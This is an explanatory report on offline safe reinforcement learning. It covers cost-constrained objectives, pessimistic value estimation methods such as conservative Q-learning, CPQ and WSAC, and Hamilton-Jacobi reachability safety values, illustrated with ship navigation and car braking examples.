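# Offline safe reinforcement learning with reachability-based safety labels and pessimistic value estimates

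## What is offline safe reinforcement learning?

Offline safe reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns from recorded data alone to control a machine or process well while respecting safety constraints. It combines two older fields. Safe reinforcement learning puts explicit constraints on a controller that learns by trial and error. In offline reinforcement learning, the program learns from a fixed set of records instead of by trial and error, and it doesn't act in the world until training is over.

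Offline safe reinforcement learning is well suited to settings where records are plentiful and mistakes are serious. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (Brahmanage and Kumar, 2026) uses the example of ships in the Singapore Strait, which is narrow and busy, with traffic lanes, anchorage zones and land close by. Nobody can let a learning program try dangerous manoeuvres there, but vessels constantly transmit their positions, speeds and headings, and the archive of those signals shows how crews have steered through the strait.

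### Reinforcement learning in brief

*Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes reinforcement learning as the problem of learning to control a dynamical system, meaning anything whose condition changes over time in response to a controller's actions.

A state describes the situation at one moment, here the position, speed and heading of the ship and of the vessels around it. An action is what the controller does next, such as turning five degrees to port. Each action leads to a new state and earns a reward, a number that scores the step, for example one point for every hundred metres gained towards the harbour. A policy is a rule that assigns each state an action, or a probability for each possible action. "Slow to six knots when another vessel is within 500 metres" could be part of a policy. An episode is one run from start to finish, in this case one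 voyage.

Later rewards usually count for less than immediate ones. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less: with $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 10 that arrives two steps from now counts as $0.9^2 \times 10 = 8.1$. The goal is a policy $\pi$ with the highest expected discounted sum of rewards,

$$J_r(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\, r(s_0, a_0) + \gamma\, r(s_1, a_1) + \gamma^2\, r(s_2, a_2) + \dots \big],$$

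where $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$.

A value function gives the same expected sum from a particular starting state. A ship's state has a higher value at the harbour mouth than far out behind slow traffic. The version that matters most here, $Q(s,a)$, is the expected discounted reward after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy from then on. Nobody knows this function exactly, so the program trains a critic, usually a neural network, to estimate it. For the ship's present state and the action "turn to port", a critic might output 42.

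Critics learn through the Bellman update, which replaces a long sum of future rewards with one observed step and an estimate of the rest:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow r(s,a) + \gamma\, Q(s', a').$$

Here $s'$ is the next state and $a'$ is the action the policy takes there. If the turn to port earns a reward of 1 and the critic estimates 50 for the next state and action, the target is $1 + 0.9 \times 50 = 46$, and training moves the old estimate of 42 towards 46. The critic learns partly from its own output, so an error in its estimate for the next state carries over to its estimate for the present one.

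Many methods pair the critic with an actor, a second network that represents the policy. Training alternates between updating the critic to estimate how good the current policy's actions are and updating the actor to make actions more likely when the critic's estimates for them are high.

### Adding a limit on cost

The standard way to include safety is the constrained Markov decision process. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, credit it to a 1999 book by the mathematician Eitan Altman. It keeps everything above and adds a second number at each step, the cost, which is positive when the controller breaks a safety constraint and zero otherwise. The ship might incur a cost of 1 for every minute inside a restricted zone. With $J_c(\pi)$ for the expected discounted sum of costs and $l$ for the cost limit, the problem is

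$$\max_\pi J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le l.$$

The formula discounts costs in the same way as rewards. As Brahmanage and Kumar note, the discounted total can therefore never exceed the largest single-step cost divided by $1-\gamma$. If each step has a cost of at most 1 and $\gamma$ is 0.99, the discounted total is at most 100, so a limit above 100 has no effect. In benchmark tests, however, the cost limit applies to the undiscounted total over an episode.

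A program that solves this problem normally needs two critics, one for reward and one for cost. *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (Tao, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the method FASP, presents both with the same Bellman update, using $r$ for the reward critic and $c$ for the cost critic.

Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises one quantity and has no place for a separate constraint. The usual remedy is a Lagrange multiplier, a number $\lambda \ge 0$ that acts as a price on cost:

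$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\; \max_\pi\; J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi) - l\big).$$

For any fixed $\lambda$, this is a standard reinforcement learning problem with the adjusted reward $r - \lambda c$, because the values of reward and cost can be combined in the same way if both use the same discount factor. Wachi and colleagues give this convenience as one reason the formulation is popular. To find the right $\lambda$, the program raises it while expected cost is above the limit and lowers it while expected cost is below.

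Adjusting the penalty weight during training can make the policy oscillate. Suppose the cost limit is 10, and there are two policies: a risky one that earns 100 and costs 15, and a safe one that earns 80 and costs 5. Each policy's score is its reward minus the weight times the amount by which its cost exceeds the limit. At a weight of 1, the risky policy scores $100 - 1 \times 5 = 95$ and the safe one $80 + 1 \times 5 = 85$, so training favours the risky policy. Its cost is over the limit, so the weight rises. At a weight of 3, the scores are 85 and 95, so training favours the safe policy and the weight falls again. The two policies tie at a weight of 2. The best permitted solution is to use each policy half the time, for a reward of 90 and a cost of 10, but a program that always moves to the higher-scoring policy keeps switching between the two.

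Liu, Zhang and Cong (2026), in *SGPC*, describe the same cycle in neural-network training. Once the policy becomes safe, the multiplier falls, the reward term dominates, and updates push the policy back out of the safe set. They also suspect that critics trained mostly on unsafe behaviour may give unreliable estimates when the policy becomes safe. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, had earlier traced the swings to the multiplier's update rule. The multiplier adds up past violations, so it keeps rising while cost is too high and peaks just as cost returns to the limit. The high multiplier then drives cost well below the limit, and the swing reverses. Making the multiplier also respond to the violation's current size and rate of change reduced the oscillations in their simulated robot tasks.

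The controllers in those experiments acted while they learned, so every swing caused real violations in the simulator. Offline, an unsafe intermediate policy harms nobody because it never acts. The problem offline is that the multiplier, both critics and the policy all train against one another, so a small error in one can grow as it passes through the others, as Zheng, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model*, the paper that introduced the method FISOR. For instance, if the cost critic's estimates are too low, the multiplier drops and the policy becomes riskier, and no new measurement of the true cost arrives to reverse the drift. Brahmanage and Kumar identify the same problem. FISOR and Brahmanage and Kumar's own method, BCRL, both address it by first working out what is safe, separately from the search for reward.

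### Average cost and safety at every step

A limit on expected cost restricts only the average, so it can allow policies that violate a safety constraint in very different ways. Suppose that a ship incurs a cost of 1 for each minute in a restricted zone and that the limit on expected cost is 10 per voyage. Under policy A, 95% of voyages never enter the zone and the other 5% spend 100 minutes in it. Under policy B, every voyage spends five minutes in the zone. Both policies have an average cost of 5, so both count as safe under this limit, but neither meets a requirement of zero violations.

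Wachi and colleagues catalogue seven ways to write a safety constraint. Four of them, with discounting left out, separate the two policies like this:

| Constraint | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected total cost of at most 10 | Met (average 5) | Met (average 5) |
| Total cost of at most 10 on every voyage | Broken | Met |
| At most a 10% chance of any violation | Met (5%) | Broken (100%) |
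| No violation at any step | Broken | Broken |

Better training does not close the gap between the first row and the last. Li, Kim and Herbert (2026) stress in *Safe Score Matching* that even the optimal solution to the average-cost problem can include individual runs that break the constraint. Averages also let low cost at one step make up for excess cost at another. A theoretical paper, *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026), contrasts this with limits that apply separately at each step, which do not allow such trade-offs.

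The right kind of constraint depends on the harm. Stooke and colleagues mention wear on a robot's parts, for which a limit on the total is sensible because small amounts add up and a little is tolerable. Such a limit does not suit collisions, because nineteen safe voyages do not make up for running aground on the twentieth. Zheng and colleagues argue that safety-critical industry needs the strict constraint, though they concede that it makes policies more cautious and can lower reward. They also object that someone has to choose the cost limit by engineering judgement, and that the best choice varies from task to task.

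Setting the cost limit to zero would give the strict version, but it works badly with learned critics. Costs are never negative, so a policy passes only if its estimated future cost is exactly zero. An approximate critic hardly ever outputs exactly zero, so the requirement rules out policies that are in fact safe. Zheng and colleagues therefore use a function $h(s)$ that can be negative. For the ship, $h$ could be the required clearance from the shore minus the actual distance. With a required clearance of 50 metres, a ship 80 metres off has $h = -30$ and a ship 20 metres off has $h = 30$. The cost equals $h$ where $h$ is positive and zero elsewhere, so a safe state can have any value of $h$ at or below zero.

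However, checking only the present state is not enough. A heavy ship heading for the shore at full speed may still be 80 metres away but already unable to turn in time. Brahmanage and Kumar call a state unrecoverable if no sequence of actions from it can prevent an eventual violation. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a method from control theory, finds such states by computing a safety value, which is the worst $h$ still to come under the best possible policy.

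In this report, a safety value of zero or below means safe, and a positive value means that a violation is unavoidable. FISOR and most related work on offline reinforcement learning use this convention. Much of control theory uses the opposite sign. For example, *CrossSafe* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) defines failure as $h < 0$ and treats states with a negative value as unsafe. Multiplying by $-1$ converts one convention to the other, and a value of zero counts as safe in both.

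### Learning from records alone

In reinforcement learning, a controller normally learns by trying actions, observing the results and adjusting. This defeats the purpose when the goal is safety, because a controller that learned about collisions this way would have to cause some. Levine and colleagues give the example of medical treatment. Clinicians would hesitate to let even a fully trained policy treat a patient, and letting a partly trained one experiment would be unacceptable. However, hospitals already have records of past treatments and their outcomes.

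An offline method treats such histories as a fixed list of transitions, each made up of a state, an action, the next state, a reward and a cost. The behaviour policy is the controller or mix of controllers that produced the list, such as the many physicians in a hospital or the many crews in the strait. Training uses only this list. Because no policy acts until training is finished, only the final policy has to be safe.

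Offline learning collects no new data, so if no crew ever took a particular fast and safe route, the program may be unable to discover it. More seriously, the program can't correct its mistakes by acting on them. Suppose a critic wrongly gives a high value to squeezing between two tankers. In online learning, the policy tries the manoeuvre, it goes badly, and the new record lowers the estimate. Offline, as Levine and colleagues explain, the wrong estimate stays. Training makes this worse because it pushes the actor towards whatever the critic rates most highly, which tends to lead it to exactly these errors. Offline methods therefore bias their estimates towards caution.

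Levine and colleagues also cite a result that quantifies this loss. Suppose a policy learns by imitation from recorded states, each labeled with the best action, and errs once in a thousand steps on states like those. Over an episode of $H$ steps, the best possible upper bound on its expected number of mistakes grows with $H^2$. If the program can also visit the states its own policy leads to and learn the best action there, the bound grows only with $H$. For 100 steps, ignoring constant factors, the bounds are 10 mistakes and 0.1. These are worst-case bounds, not forecasts, but the reason behind them is general. One mistake can take the controller into a situation unlike any in the records, where its low error rate no longer applies, and it may keep making mistakes until the episode ends.

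The usual protection is to keep the new policy close to the behaviour policy, where the estimates rest on data. This adds a second constraint to the problem:

$$\max_\pi J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le l \quad \text{and} \quad D(\pi \,\|\, \pi_\beta) \le \epsilon.$$

Here $\pi_\beta$ is the behaviour policy, $D$ measures how far two policies' action probabilities differ, and $\epsilon$ is the maximum difference allowed. In *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, Keswani, Kumar and colleagues (2026) say that a method has to balance reward, safety and closeness to the data.

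The three conflict in practice. In the strait, maximising reward pushes the policy toward fast routes that few crews took, where the critics are least reliable. Maximising safety pushes it toward wide margins and low speed or, at the extreme, staying in port. Staying close to the data means doing what the crews did, and the records normally include both safe and unsafe voyages. A small $\epsilon$ keeps the policy where the estimates are trustworthy, but if most of the crews cut through the restricted zone, it can also exclude every policy that meets the cost limit.

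## Why do value estimates learned from fixed data need to be pessimistic?

A critic outputs a value for any pair of state and action, including actions that nobody took in that state. It estimates those values by extrapolating from other records, and researchers call the gap between such an estimate and the true value extrapolation error. Even if the estimates are too low as often as too high, the errors don't cancel out, because training looks for the action with the highest estimated value and so picks out the overestimates.

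### How training selects its own errors

Many critics learn from a version of the Bellman update that assumes the best-looking action at the next step:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow r(s,a) + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a').$$

Suppose that in the next state a ship can either slow down or turn sharply, and that both actions have a true value of 0. Crews often slowed down there, so the critic's estimate for slowing down is accurate. No crew turned sharply, so the estimate for turning is off by a random amount that averages zero and has a standard deviation of 3. The update uses the larger of the two estimates, which is 0 when the error is negative and the error itself when it is positive. On average, the update therefore uses a value of about 1.2 instead of 0, even though neither estimate is biased on its own.

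The bias grows with the number of actions. With ten actions of true value 0 and independent normal errors of standard deviation 1, the highest estimate averages about 1.54. The update then passes this error back to earlier states. If there is no reward, the discount factor is 0.99 and every update adds the same bias, the estimate is 1.52 too high after one update, 3.03 after two and about 97 after a hundred. It levels off at

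$$\frac{0.99 \times 1.54}{1 - 0.99} \approx 152,$$

while the true value is still 0. This is a bad case, because it assumes independent errors at every step, and a real network's errors for similar actions tend to go together.

Even when a method with an actor doesn't compute a maximum, the actor has the same effect. Xu, Zhan and Zhu (2021), in *Constraints Penalized Q-learning for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, note that the actor can drift towards unseen actions with overestimated values. *Q-Distribution guided Q-learning for offline reinforcement learning* (2024) reports that the action with the highest estimated value is often out of distribution.

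### Cost errors do harm in the other direction

A policy that has to stay under a cost limit selects actions with low estimated cost, so it favors underestimates. Suppose the limit is 19 and ten actions each have a true future cost of 20. With the same random errors as before, the lowest of the ten estimates averages 18.46, so the policy appears to meet the limit even though every available action exceeds it.

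The same thing happens with safety values. Zheng and colleagues point out that taking the minimum over all next actions can use values for unseen actions and severely underestimate the danger.

A pessimistic method therefore biases reward estimates down and cost estimates up. Lowering the reward estimates also helps safety, because an inflated one can lead the policy to steer a ship into water that no crew has sailed, where the cost estimates are also guesses. A cost estimate that is too high can rule out a safe and useful action, but this only loses reward, whereas one that is too low can put the ship aground.

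### Penalising unseen actions

Conservative Q-learning, which Aviral Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2020, adds a penalty to the critic's training loss. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Mobility Robustness Optimization* (2025) gives the version for a finite list of actions:

$$\text{loss} = \text{Bellman error} + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{s \sim D}\Big[\log \sum_{a} e^{Q(s,a)} - \mathbb{E}_{a \sim D}\, Q(s,a)\Big].$$

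The Bellman error is the squared difference between the critic's estimate and the target from the Bellman update. In the penalty, $D$ is the dataset and $\alpha$ sets its strength. The logarithm is a smooth version of the maximum over all actions, and the last term is the average value of the recorded actions. The penalty is therefore large when the critic's estimate for some action is much higher than its estimates for the recorded actions.

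Suppose a state has one recorded action with an estimate of 5 and two unrecorded actions with estimates of 5 and 8. The smooth maximum is about 8.1, so the penalty is about 3.1. A gradient step that reduces the penalty lowers the estimate of 8 with weight 0.91, lowers the unrecorded estimate of 5 with weight 0.05, and raises the recorded action's estimate with weight 0.95. The step therefore lowers the highest estimate most, which is where an overestimate would do the most damage. Once the unrecorded estimates are well below the recorded one, the penalty is close to zero.

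A steering angle can take infinitely many values, so the sum is impossible to compute exactly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual solution, which is to penalise a sample of actions, some drawn from the current policy and others at random. Some versions also adjust $\alpha$ during training to keep the critic conservative without making its values too low to be useful.

Shimizu and Levine (2024), in *Strategically Conservative Q-Learning*, argue that the penalty in conservative Q-learning lowers too many value estimates, both in unseen regions and around them. Their alternative separates unseen actions that are easy to estimate from those that are hard. If crews turned by 5 and by 10 degrees, a network can probably interpolate the value of a 7-degree turn, but a 40-degree turn requires extrapolation. Shimizu and Levine prove that their method's values are still conservative,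 though potentially much less so than those of conservative Q-learning.

The approach is still in use. *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines conservative estimation with targets that span several recorded steps and so depend less on the critic's own estimates. On simulated walking and running robots, this method matched or beat several methods that measure the critic's uncertainty.

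### Taking the worst of several critics

Another remedy is to train several critics from different random starting points and use the least favourable estimate:

$$\hat Q_r(s,a) = \min_i Q_{r,i}(s,a), \qquad \hat Q_c(s,a) = \max_i Q_{c,i}(s,a).$$

Two critics' estimates tend to be close together for actions with many records and further apart for actions with few, so using the lower estimate makes a larger correction where data is scarce. If the critics have independent normal errors, the lower estimate is on average 0.56 standard deviations below the true value. That is about 0.06 for a well-recorded action with a standard deviation of 0.1, and about 1.7 for an unseen action with a standard deviation of 3.

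Two critics may not be enough to cancel the selection effect. In the example with ten actions of value 0, using the lower of two independent estimates for each action reduces the average maximum from 1.54 to about 0.67, and using the lowest of four reduces it to about 0. These figures assume independent errors, but critics trained on the same records often make the same mistakes. If all of their estimates for the gap between two tankers are too high, the lowest estimate is also too high.

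Xu and colleagues take the lower of two reward critics but use a single cost critic, because taking the lower of two cost estimates would make underestimation worse. FOCAL, the 2026 method of Keswani and colleagues, also takes the lower of two reward critics, but it takes the higher of two critics for the safety value. Tao and colleagues train four reward critics and four cost critics in FASP.

### Learning only from recorded actions

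Implicit Q-learning, which Kostrikov, Nair and Levine introduced in 2021, avoids asking about unseen actions at all while the critic trains. It adds a second network, $V(s)$, which estimates the value of a state. The target for the critic becomes

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow r(s,a) + \gamma V(s'),$$

which contains no next action. If $V$ were simply the average value of the recorded actions, the critic would only learn how well the crews did. The aim is to estimate how well a ship could do by choosing the best of the crews' actions, so $V$ has to be close to the maximum over recorded actions.

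Expectile regression provides this. Ordinary least squares treats errors above and below the fit equally and gives the average. Expectile regression multiplies each squared error by a weight that depends on its sign:

$$L^{\omega}(u) = \big|\omega - \mathbb{1}(u<0)\big|\,u^2, \qquad u = Q(s,a) - V(s),$$

where $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the condition in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Errors where the recorded action is better than the fit have weight $\omega$, and the others have weight $1-\omega$.

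Suppose that the recorded actions in a state have values of 0 and 10 equally often and that $\omega = 0.9$. The best fit $v$ is where the two weighted pulls balance:

$$0.9\,(10 - v) = 0.1\,v, \quad \text{so} \quad v = 9.$$

With equal weights, the fit would be 5. With the weights reversed, so that errors below the fit count nine times as much as errors above it, the fit would be 1. FISOR uses the reversed weights for safety values, where the best action has the lowest value.

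As $\omega$ approaches 1, the fit approaches the maximum value over actions that the behaviour policy might take. At lower weights, it also depends on how common each action is. If one recorded action in ten has the value 10 and the rest have the value 0, a weight of 0.9 gives a fit of 5, and a weight of 0.99 gives about 9.2. A higher weight makes better use of rare good actions, but it also makes the fit more sensitive to recorded actions that the critic overrates. The selection effect therefore remains, but it is weaker because the data support every action in the comparison.

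Recent methods have kept this idea. FOCAL trains its reward critics with implicit Q-learning and takes the minimum of two critics. Brahmanage and Kumar designed BCRL to work with implicit Q-learning or either of two successors, XQL and SparseQL, which replace the expectile loss with other asymmetric losses. The protection covers only the critic's training, so the final policy still needs a way to stay near the recorded actions.

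### Treating unseen actions as unsafe

Xu and colleagues made an early attempt to build pessimism into safe offline learning with Constraints Penalized Q-Learning (CPQ). They argue that when the data mix safe and unsafe records, a cost limit can conflict with a constraint that keeps the policy close to the data, and that learning only from the safe records loses the high-reward steps in the unsafe ones. CPQ drops the explicit closeness constraint and assigns a high cost to unseen actions.

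The method has to detect unseen actions before it can penalise them. It trains a conditional variational autoencoder, a pair of networks that compresses an action in a given state into a short code and then reconstructs the action. Training keeps the codes of common recorded actions close to a standard normal distribution. When the policy proposes an action whose code is too far from that distribution, CPQ counts it as unseen. The cost critic then minimises

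$$\mathbb{E}_{D}\big[(Q_c - \mathcal{T}^{\pi} Q_c)^2\big] - \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{s \sim D,\, a \sim \nu}\big[Q_c(s,a)\big],$$

where $\mathcal{T}^{\pi} Q_c$ is the Bellman target and $\nu$ produces the flagged actions. The minus sign rewards the critic for raising their cost. Training adjusts $\alpha$ until the average estimated cost of the flagged actions reaches 1.5 times the cost limit. *Deep Generative Models for Offline Policy Learning* (2024), a survey, presents this as an extension of conservative Q-learning. Unlike conservative Q-learning, however, CPQ leaves an action alone if the policy proposes it and it resembles the data.

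The reward critic then ignores the future value of any action whose estimated cost exceeds the limit $l$:

$$Q_r(s,a) \leftarrow r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \pi}\big[\mathbb{1}(Q_c(s',a') \le l)\; Q_r(s',a')\big].$$

The policy maximises the same filtered score, $\mathbb{1}(Q_c \le l)\,Q_r$. Suppose the limit is 10, steering through the gap between two tankers has an estimated reward of 60 and cost of 4, and turning to port has a reward of 42 and cost of 6. Without the correction, the policy would choose the gap. If no crew ever tried the gap, CPQ raises its estimated cost towards 15, its score drops to 0, and the policy turns to port. A score of 0 is pessimistic only if rewards are never negative, as Xu and colleagues assume. In a task with a reward of −1 for every minute at sea, 0 would be the best possible score, so the filter would favour unsafe actions.

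Xu and colleagues call their own cost critic "distorted". The raised costs can spill over to recorded actions that are close to the flagged ones, and policies trained directly on these costs with a Lagrange multiplier did poorly in their early tests. That is why CPQ uses the cost critic only as a filter. Their analysis also shows how the distortion spreads. Each update adds

$$\frac{\alpha}{2} \cdot \frac{\nu(a \mid s)}{\pi_\beta(a \mid s)}$$

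to the estimated cost, and later updates carry the addition back to earlier states. An ordinary recorded action can therefore look expensive because it leads to a state where the policy might try something new. The formula also divides by the behaviour policy's probability of the action, so the proof covers rare actions but not those with no probability at all in the data.

Too much pessimism can make a policy passive. If the filter rejects every action the policy proposes in some state, all the scores are 0 and give the actor no basis for choosing between actions. The published evidence shows a milder effect. In the original tests on simulated robots, CPQ's cost was sometimes well under the limit, which Xu and colleagues attribute to recorded actions that the detector had wrongly flagged. Tao and colleagues argue more broadly that conservative Bellman updates often produce overly cautious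 policies. CPQ can also exceed the cost limit. *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that it did so on at least one of eight DSRL tasks. FASP keeps the penalty that raises the cost of unseen actions and adds another that lowers their reward.

### What the theory guarantees

Amani and Yang (2021), in *Doubly Pessimistic Algorithms for Strictly Safe Off-Policy Optimization*, prove guarantees for learning that is pessimistic about both reward and cost. Episodes last $H$ steps, and the reward and cost at each step are between 0 and 1. At every step and in every state, the expected immediate cost of the policy's action must be at most $\tau$.

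The algorithm estimates the cost $\hat C_h(s,a)$ from data, along with an error bar $B_h(s,a)$ that holds everywhere with high probability. It allows a policy only if the cost stays within the limit even at the top of the error bar:

$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\big[\hat C_h(s,a) + B_h(s,a)\big] \le \tau.$$

The method then picks the allowed policy with the highest estimated reward value after subtracting a second error bar, $B'_h(s,a)$. If the estimated cost of an action is 0.3 and the limit is 0.5, the action is allowed when the cost error bar is 0.1, for a total of 0.4, but excluded when it is 0.25, for a total of 0.55.

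Thin data could exclude everything, so Amani and Yang assume a known policy $\pi^0$ whose cost is strictly below the limit in every state. The algorithm can always fall back on it. Under this assumption, the learned policy is safe with high probability, and its reward falls short of the best safe policy $\pi^*$ by at most

$$\max_{\pi \in \{\pi^*,\, \pi^0\}} \sum_{h=1}^{H} \alpha_h\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\bar B_h(s_h,a_h)\big], \qquad \alpha_h = 2 + \frac{2H}{\tau - \max_s \tau_h(s)}.$$

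Here $\bar B_h$ is the larger of the two error bars and $\tau_h(s)$ is the cost of the known safe policy. The data only need to cover the paths of the best safe policy and the known safe policy.

The safety constraint increases $\alpha_h$, which would be 2 in the corresponding bound without the constraint. With 100 steps, a cost limit of 0.5 and a known policy whose cost is at most 0.3, $\alpha_h$ is $2 + 200/0.2 = 1{,}002$. Total reward cannot exceed 100 in this case, so the bound is useful only if the average error bar is below about 0.001. For problems where rewards, costs and transitions are linear in known features, Amani and Yang prove that the shortfall shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{K}$ for $K$ recorded episodes, but this result also requires well-explored data.

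The theory depends heavily on the assumption of a known safe policy. A policy can meet the limit in every state only if every state is recoverable, so the theory does not cover a heavy ship that can no longer stop before the shore. The theory also needs valid error bars, which a neural network does not provide by default. Amani and Yang tested their algorithm on a simulated pendulum with 50 states and 15 actions, a problem small enough to calculate the error bars.

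Wei, Ghosh and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarially Trained Weighted Actor-Critic for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, replace error bars with critics that look for the worst case. Many different critics can fit the same records about equally well, because the records say little about unseen actions. Their method, WSAC, uses critics that fit the data and also make the current policy look bad compared with the recorded actions:

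$$f_r = \arg\min_f \big[\mathcal{L}(\pi,f) + \beta\,\mathcal{E}_r(\pi,f)\big], \qquad f_c = \arg\max_f \big[\lambda\,\mathcal{L}(\pi,f) - \beta\,\mathcal{E}_c(\pi,f)\big].$$

$\mathcal{L}(\pi,f)$ is the average value that critic $f$ gives the policy's actions minus the average value it gives the recorded actions. $\mathcal{E}_r$ and $\mathcal{E}_c$ measure how badly a critic violates the Bellman equation, and a larger $\beta$ makes the critic fit the data more closely. If two critics fit the voyages equally well but give different estimates for the gap between the tankers, WSAC uses the lower reward estimate and the higher cost estimate. Wei and colleagues call the cost critic "optimistic" because its estimates are high, but a high cost estimate is pessimistic.

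The actor then maximises

$$f_r(s,a) - \lambda\,\big[f_c(s,a) - f_c(s,\pi_{\text{ref}})\big]_+,$$

where $[x]_+$ is $x$ if positive and 0 otherwise, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference policy, for example the behaviour policy. The penalty applies only to actions that look more costly than the reference policy's. The weight $\lambda$ is fixed and large, unlike an ordinary Lagrange multiplier. An adjustable multiplier takes training through many intermediate policies, and Wei and colleagues conjecture that the data would have to cover all of them. For safety that would mean recording every dangerous state and action. WSAC's guarantee requires coverage of the reference policy only.

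With high probability, and leaving out errors from optimisation and from the limits of the networks, the guarantee is

$$J_r(\pi_{\text{ref}}) - J_r(\hat\pi) \lesssim \varepsilon_N, \qquad J_c(\hat\pi) - J_c(\pi_{\text{ref}}) \lesssim \varepsilon_N + \frac{1}{(1-\gamma)\lambda},$$

where $\hat\pi$ is the learned policy, $J_r$ and $J_c$ are averages per step, and $\varepsilon_N$ shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$ for $N$ records. Four times as much data halves it. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a weight of 1,000 keeps the last term at 0.1. The promise is relative: the new policy should earn at least about as much as the reference at no more than about the same cost. If the reference policy runs aground regularly, the theorem allows the new one to do so too.

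On four DSRL tasks, a neural-network version of WSAC had an average normalised cost between 0.27 and 0.67, so it met the limit on all of them. But on PointPush, where a simulated robot pushes a box, its normalised reward was only 0.07, while plain imitation of the data earned 0.13 and also met the limit. FOCAL and BCRL have since used simpler tools, expectile-style losses and recorded actions, instead of adversarial critics.

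### Safe behaviour from the wrong rewards

Pessimism can sometimes produce safe behaviour without any information about safety. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) used standard offline methods to train policies with three kinds of wrong reward: zero everywhere, random numbers, and the true reward multiplied by $-1$. When a simulated one-legged robot had to hop forward without falling, these policies often did much better than the behaviour policy and stayed upright for longer, although none of the rewards encouraged this.

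This happens because a method that is pessimistic enough acts as if it were penalised for leaving the data. Li and colleagues prove that it approximately solves a constrained problem with a hidden cost of 1 for each state-action pair outside the data and 0 for each pair inside. They call this tendency to stay within the data a survival instinct. Whether it leads to good behaviour depends on the data. In the hopping records, an episode ends when the robot falls, so the long recordings are those in which it stayed up. A policy that tries to stay within the data as long as possible therefore learns to hop.

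Plain imitation copies actions that are common in the data, even if the recordings that contain them soon break off. A pessimistic critic gives a low value to the point where a recording breaks off, and Bellman updates pass that low value back to the actions that led there.

For safety, the theorem requires that the data cover only safe states and that some safe policy can stay within the data. The behaviour policy can be unsafe, because researchers can remove the unsafe states afterwards. Li and colleagues tried this on a collection of safety tasks. They deleted every step with a positive cost and ran two unmodified offline methods, ATAC and PSPI, on the rest. The results were comparable to those of the best specialised safe method for each task, which used all the data and the cost target. Costs were generally low, except on tasks where a robot has to move in a circle. Li and colleagues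 describe these results as preliminary.

The effect was weaker when the data showed many ways to survive. With recordings from a varied mix of policies, wrong rewards generally gave worse results than true ones. For a simulated running robot whose recordings were all the same length, training on wrong rewards mostly gave results no better than the behaviour policy's. The type of pessimism also mattered. On a walking task where other methods succeeded with wrong rewards, conservative Q-learning failed almost completely.

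These findings make safety benchmarks harder to interpret. If an ordinary pessimistic method stays safe because the data are mostly safe, a specialised method's good safety results on the same data may owe little to its safety component. Li and colleagues recommend training with wrong rewards as a control, to separate the effect of the reward from the effect of the data.

Deleting steps that incur a cost also leaves some dangerous states in the data. A ship that is 80 metres from the shore and unable to stop has not yet incurred any cost, so the filter keeps that step. A pessimistic critic can detect the danger only indirectly, because the data for every voyage through that state ends soon afterwards.

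## How does Hamilton-Jacobi reachability decide which states are safe?

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability checks whether any policy starting from a given state could avoid a violation. For example, a car travelling towards a wall at 20 m/s that can brake at 5 m/s² needs $20^2/(2 \times 5) = 40$ metres to stop. At 30 metres from the wall it has not crashed yet, but even under full braking it will hit the wall two seconds later at 10 m/s, so that state is unrecoverable. At 50 metres it can stop with 10 metres to spare, so that state is viable.

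### The safety value

The constraint function $h$ is positive when the state breaks a constraint. For the car, let $x$ be the distance to the wall, $v$ the speed, and $h = -x$. A positive $h$ is then how far past the wall's face the car would be if the wall had not stopped it.

The safety value of a policy is the largest $h$ along the path that the policy produces, and the safety value of a state is the lowest that any policy can achieve:

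$$V_h^{\pi}(s) = \max_{t \ge 0} h(s_t), \qquad V_h(s) = \min_{\pi} V_h^{\pi}(s), \qquad s_0 = s.$$

The car's best policy is to brake fully, and $h$ is largest where the car stops. Its safety value is therefore the stopping distance minus the distance available:

$$V_h(x, v) = \frac{v^2}{10} - x.$$

At 20 m/s, this gives −10 at 50 metres, 0 at 40 metres and 10 at 30 metres.

The sign of $V_h(s)$ shows whether $s$ is viable because the largest value of $h$ along a trajectory is at or below zero exactly when $h$ is at or below zero at every step. If $V_h(s) \le 0$, the best policy from $s$ keeps $h$ at or below zero at every step. If $V_h(s) > 0$, every policy has at least one step where $h$ is positive. *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues, 2021) calls the set of all viable states the safe set or viability kernel.

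A controller also needs to know which actions are safe. For deterministic dynamics, where each action has only one possible outcome, the safety value of an action is

$$Q_h(s,a) = \max\{h(s),\, V_h(s')\}, \qquad V_h(s) = \min_a Q_h(s,a).$$

Suppose the car is 45 metres from the wall at 20 m/s and chooses an action once a second. If it coasts, it will be 25 metres away at the same speed, where the safety value is $40 - 25 = 15$ and a crash is unavoidable. If it brakes, it will be 27.5 metres away at 15 m/s, where the safety value is $22.5 - 27.5 = -5$, so it can still stop before the wall.

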